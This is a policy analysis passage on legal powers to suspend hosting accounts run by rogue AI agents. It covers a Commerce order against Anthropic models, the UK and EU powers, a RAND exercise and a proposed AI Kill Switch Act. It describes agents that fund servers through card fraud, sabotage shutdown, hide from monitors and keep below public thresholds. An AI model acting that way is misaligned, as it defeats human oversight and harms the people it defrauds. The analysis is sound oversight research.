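Whether these provisions apply depends on whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export". But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the weights. The department has said that potential access alone is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The department could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training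 another model on its replies. Harvard Law Review calls that argument weak, because the regulations also exclude compiled software, even though a determined person can reverse-engineer it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the authority plausible. He suggests that some of the models' answers might be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign access would require evidence that Anthropic's filters didn't work. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it.

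The letter was issued quickly partly because few people had to approve it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, testified that no other agencies reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress (2026) from both parties asked the department for its evidence and its criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether it had first given Anthropic a request to fix the problem. David Sacks, a former White House adviser whom Rozenshtein quotes, said the government had made that request and Anthropic had refused.

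On June 26 the department let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, but kept the right to reimpose them. A customer had sued on June 23, but the models came back before any court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

The episode shows that an agency can shut down a known company's service within hours, even on a doubtful legal basis. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald, and few companies would risk those to challenge an order. The episode is a much weaker guide to suspending a rogue AI population, because Anthropic could switch off its models centrally and nobody can do that for 200 accounts at five hosts. If the department sent similar letters to the hosts, they could object that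 renting out computers is not an export and that an AI agent has no nationality.

The order also affected far more people than the government had named, because Anthropic could not tell the named people from the others. A host with poor records would have the same problem. If E received an order to suspend "all accounts linked to the rogue population" and couldn't identify those accounts, it might suspend every customer who paid in cryptocurrency.

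### Informal pressure and searches for the government

Officials often ask before they issue an order. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Asking is lawful, but the First Amendment bars officials from using threats to make a company punish someone's speech.

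The Supreme Court applied this rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers and banks to stop dealing with it. The NRA said she hinted to executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in one meeting that she would overlook other violations if they dropped gun groups. The Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, broke the rule. An appeals court later shielded Vullo from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

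*Vullo* would rarely prevent an official from requesting suspensions over card fraud, because such a request is not aimed at anyone's opinions. A conflict is more likely if the official adds a political website to a list of rogue accounts and reminds the hosts of a pending investigation. A host should therefore ask the official to put the request in writing, include the evidence, and say whether they claim legal power to compel the suspension.

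The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by a private company acting on its own initiative. If officials ask a host to search its customers' machines, a court may treat the host as the government's agent, in which case a search without a warrant may be unlawful.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software used a hash to recognise one of four images attached to an email as child abuse material. AOL closed the account and forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four images. A federal appeals court held that the center was a governmental entity, or at least the government's agent, largely because Congress had given it special duties and powers. The court also held that the center had gone further than AOL by opening the email, and had therefore carried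 out a search of its own.

The operator of the hosts' shared list could be in the same position if a statute gave it duties and the government funded it. This risk helps explain why Kelly and Saade advise hosts to keep agencies out of their consortium. C can safely search its records to protect its own business and then report what it finds. If an FBI officer sat on the consortium's board and chose which scripts to look for, a defence lawyer could argue that C had searched on the FBI's behalf. This may not matter for the suspension itself, but it could spoil the prosecution of a human who turned out to be running the agents.

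### Powers in Britain and the European Union

Britain has no statute specifically for suspending rogue AI accounts, but it has a broad emergency one. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or if war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. The regulations can ban activities and confiscate property. A population of rogue AIs that attacked hospitals might meet the test, but one that only used card fraud to pay for hosting would not.

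The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add a power to give directions for national security, as MPs noted in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would also have Ofcom regulate larger data centres. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the threshold as 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. A reseller like E, which owns no data centre, would not meet that threshold.

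An amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have gone further by letting a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system that the centre uses or deploys, in a catastrophic emergency. The minister could have used either power only if the emergency involved an AI system that a data centre made available to many people in Britain or to essential services. The amendment would probably not have covered a rogue agent's private copy, because it is available to nobody else.

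In September the government rejected a similar proposal in the House of Lords, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026). It argued that blocking models in Britain would not prevent their misuse elsewhere. This is a fair objection to a national ban on a model, but a weaker one to suspending accounts, because agents removed from British machines could no longer use them. On October 19 the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that it would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Neither account mentions a power to shut machines down.

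Several European Union powers each cover part of a coordinated suspension. Under the Digital Services Act, national courts and authorities can order a host to act against specific illegal content, and must tell the host the reasons and how to appeal. The same act has a crisis procedure, but it applies only to very large platforms and search engines. The AI Act allows the European Commission to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but this does not stop copies already running elsewhere. An authority would probably have to rely on national police powers to suspend accounts that host no illegal content, and could need a separate order in each country where a host is based.

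### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, used to test how officials might handle such a crisis. They ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 participants played the president's senior security advisers. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest.

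In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half took place a week later, when the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had taken over factories.

Participants first wanted to know who was responsible, because the best response to a Chinese attack was incompatible with the best response to rogue agents. If China had attacked, they favoured preparing for conflict in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If the agents were rogue, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and in all four runs they wanted a back channel to Beijing to arrange this. They also thought some measures were worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

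Participants judged the government poorly equipped to shut down systems selectively. It didn't know which systems were most at risk, and it would need the companies that made and ran them to cooperate. Participants also wanted a plan for finding, tracking and stopping compromised systems, and thought the country had not done the work needed to write one.

These discussions involved a few dozen people, so they show what experienced officials and analysts worry about, not what would work. The shutdown problem they discussed also concerned robots and infrastructure, whereas a host can stop a rented server with a command. Not knowing who is responsible is less of an obstacle to suspending accounts than to preparing for war, because card fraud breaks a host's rules whoever commits it.

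### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

The argument for granting authority in advance is that a crisis leaves no time to decide who is in charge. If the law names the official, the evidence required and the permitted measures, hosts can build the necessary software and rehearse. Published criteria also make it harder for the government to use the power against a company it dislikes, as some people suspected it had done with the order to Anthropic. For this reason, Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process.

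The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced on July 23, takes this approach. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order an AI provider to suspend an account, stop running a model or shut it down after any of four events:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct
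- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. A and B might be covered because of the AI services they sell. C, D and E probably would not be, and a small public model such as the one in Palisade's tests would fall below the computing threshold.

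The list also shows that thresholds are hard to set. At $400,000 of losses a month, the 200 accounts would take more than 20 years to reach $100 million. But many ordinary software faults could count as pursuing an unintended goal. And if the thresholds are public, agents can try to stay just below them.

Case-by-case judgement avoids these problems because officials can respond to an incident that nobody foresaw. Kessler defended it when he told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But under this approach, the order to Anthropic cut off a service to the company's customers without warning, and other developers could not tell what would prompt a similar order against them.

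Combining legal rules with judgement would suit hosts better than either alone. The law could set who decides, what evidence they need and how long a suspension lasts, and leave the decision on each account to judgement. The test could be the evidence for a link, such as two independent indicators and proof of abuse at one host, rather than the damage done, because coordinated suspension is meant to work before the damage is large.

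### Appeal, compensation and expiry

Existing and proposed powers differ widely in how they treat mistakes.

| Power | How to challenge it | Compensation | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US temporary restraining order | Ask the judge to lift it | From the applicant's security | After 14 days, unless extended |
| Commerce's letter to Anthropic | No procedure in the letter | None offered | No fixed date |
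| AI Kill Switch Act | Petition within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court | None | No fixed date |
| Sobel's amendment | High Court | High Court may order it | No fixed date |
| UK emergency regulations | Courts and Parliament | Optional | After 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an order would stay in force during an appeal. The government would have five days to answer a petition, and an unanswered petition would count as refused. A company that petitioned at the end of the 48 hours might not get an answer until a week after the order. Keeping the order in force makes sense, because a rogue agent with a stolen identity could otherwise gain time by appealing. But only the company that received the order could petition. If A received an order that wrongly covered the animation studio, the studio would depend on A to object, and A might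 not bother for a customer who pays $100 a month.

An order requiring hosts to suspend accounts should let each affected customer appeal and have a person decide the appeal within a day or two. The customer could prove who they are and explain their link to the suspected abuse, while the host kept the machines stopped and the files intact.

Compensation might not cost much if the evidence is good. In the earlier example, two independent indicators matched about 10 innocent customers. If each lost $3,000, as the studio did, compensation would total about $30,000. If the indicators shared a common cause and matched 300 innocent customers, it would be $900,000. Requiring compensation would therefore give whoever issued the order a reason to check for common causes first. Emergency law already requires just compensation when the president takes over or closes facilities under Section 706 of the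 Communications Act.

An expiry date means the authority must produce new evidence or end the suspension. But if the machines restarted automatically when the order lapsed, the agents would get back their servers, files and wallets. To prevent this, the hosts could use the 14 days to review every account and, under their own terms of service, terminate those they confirmed as rogue. They would restore the customers they had cleared and ask the authority to renew the order only for accounts still in doubt.
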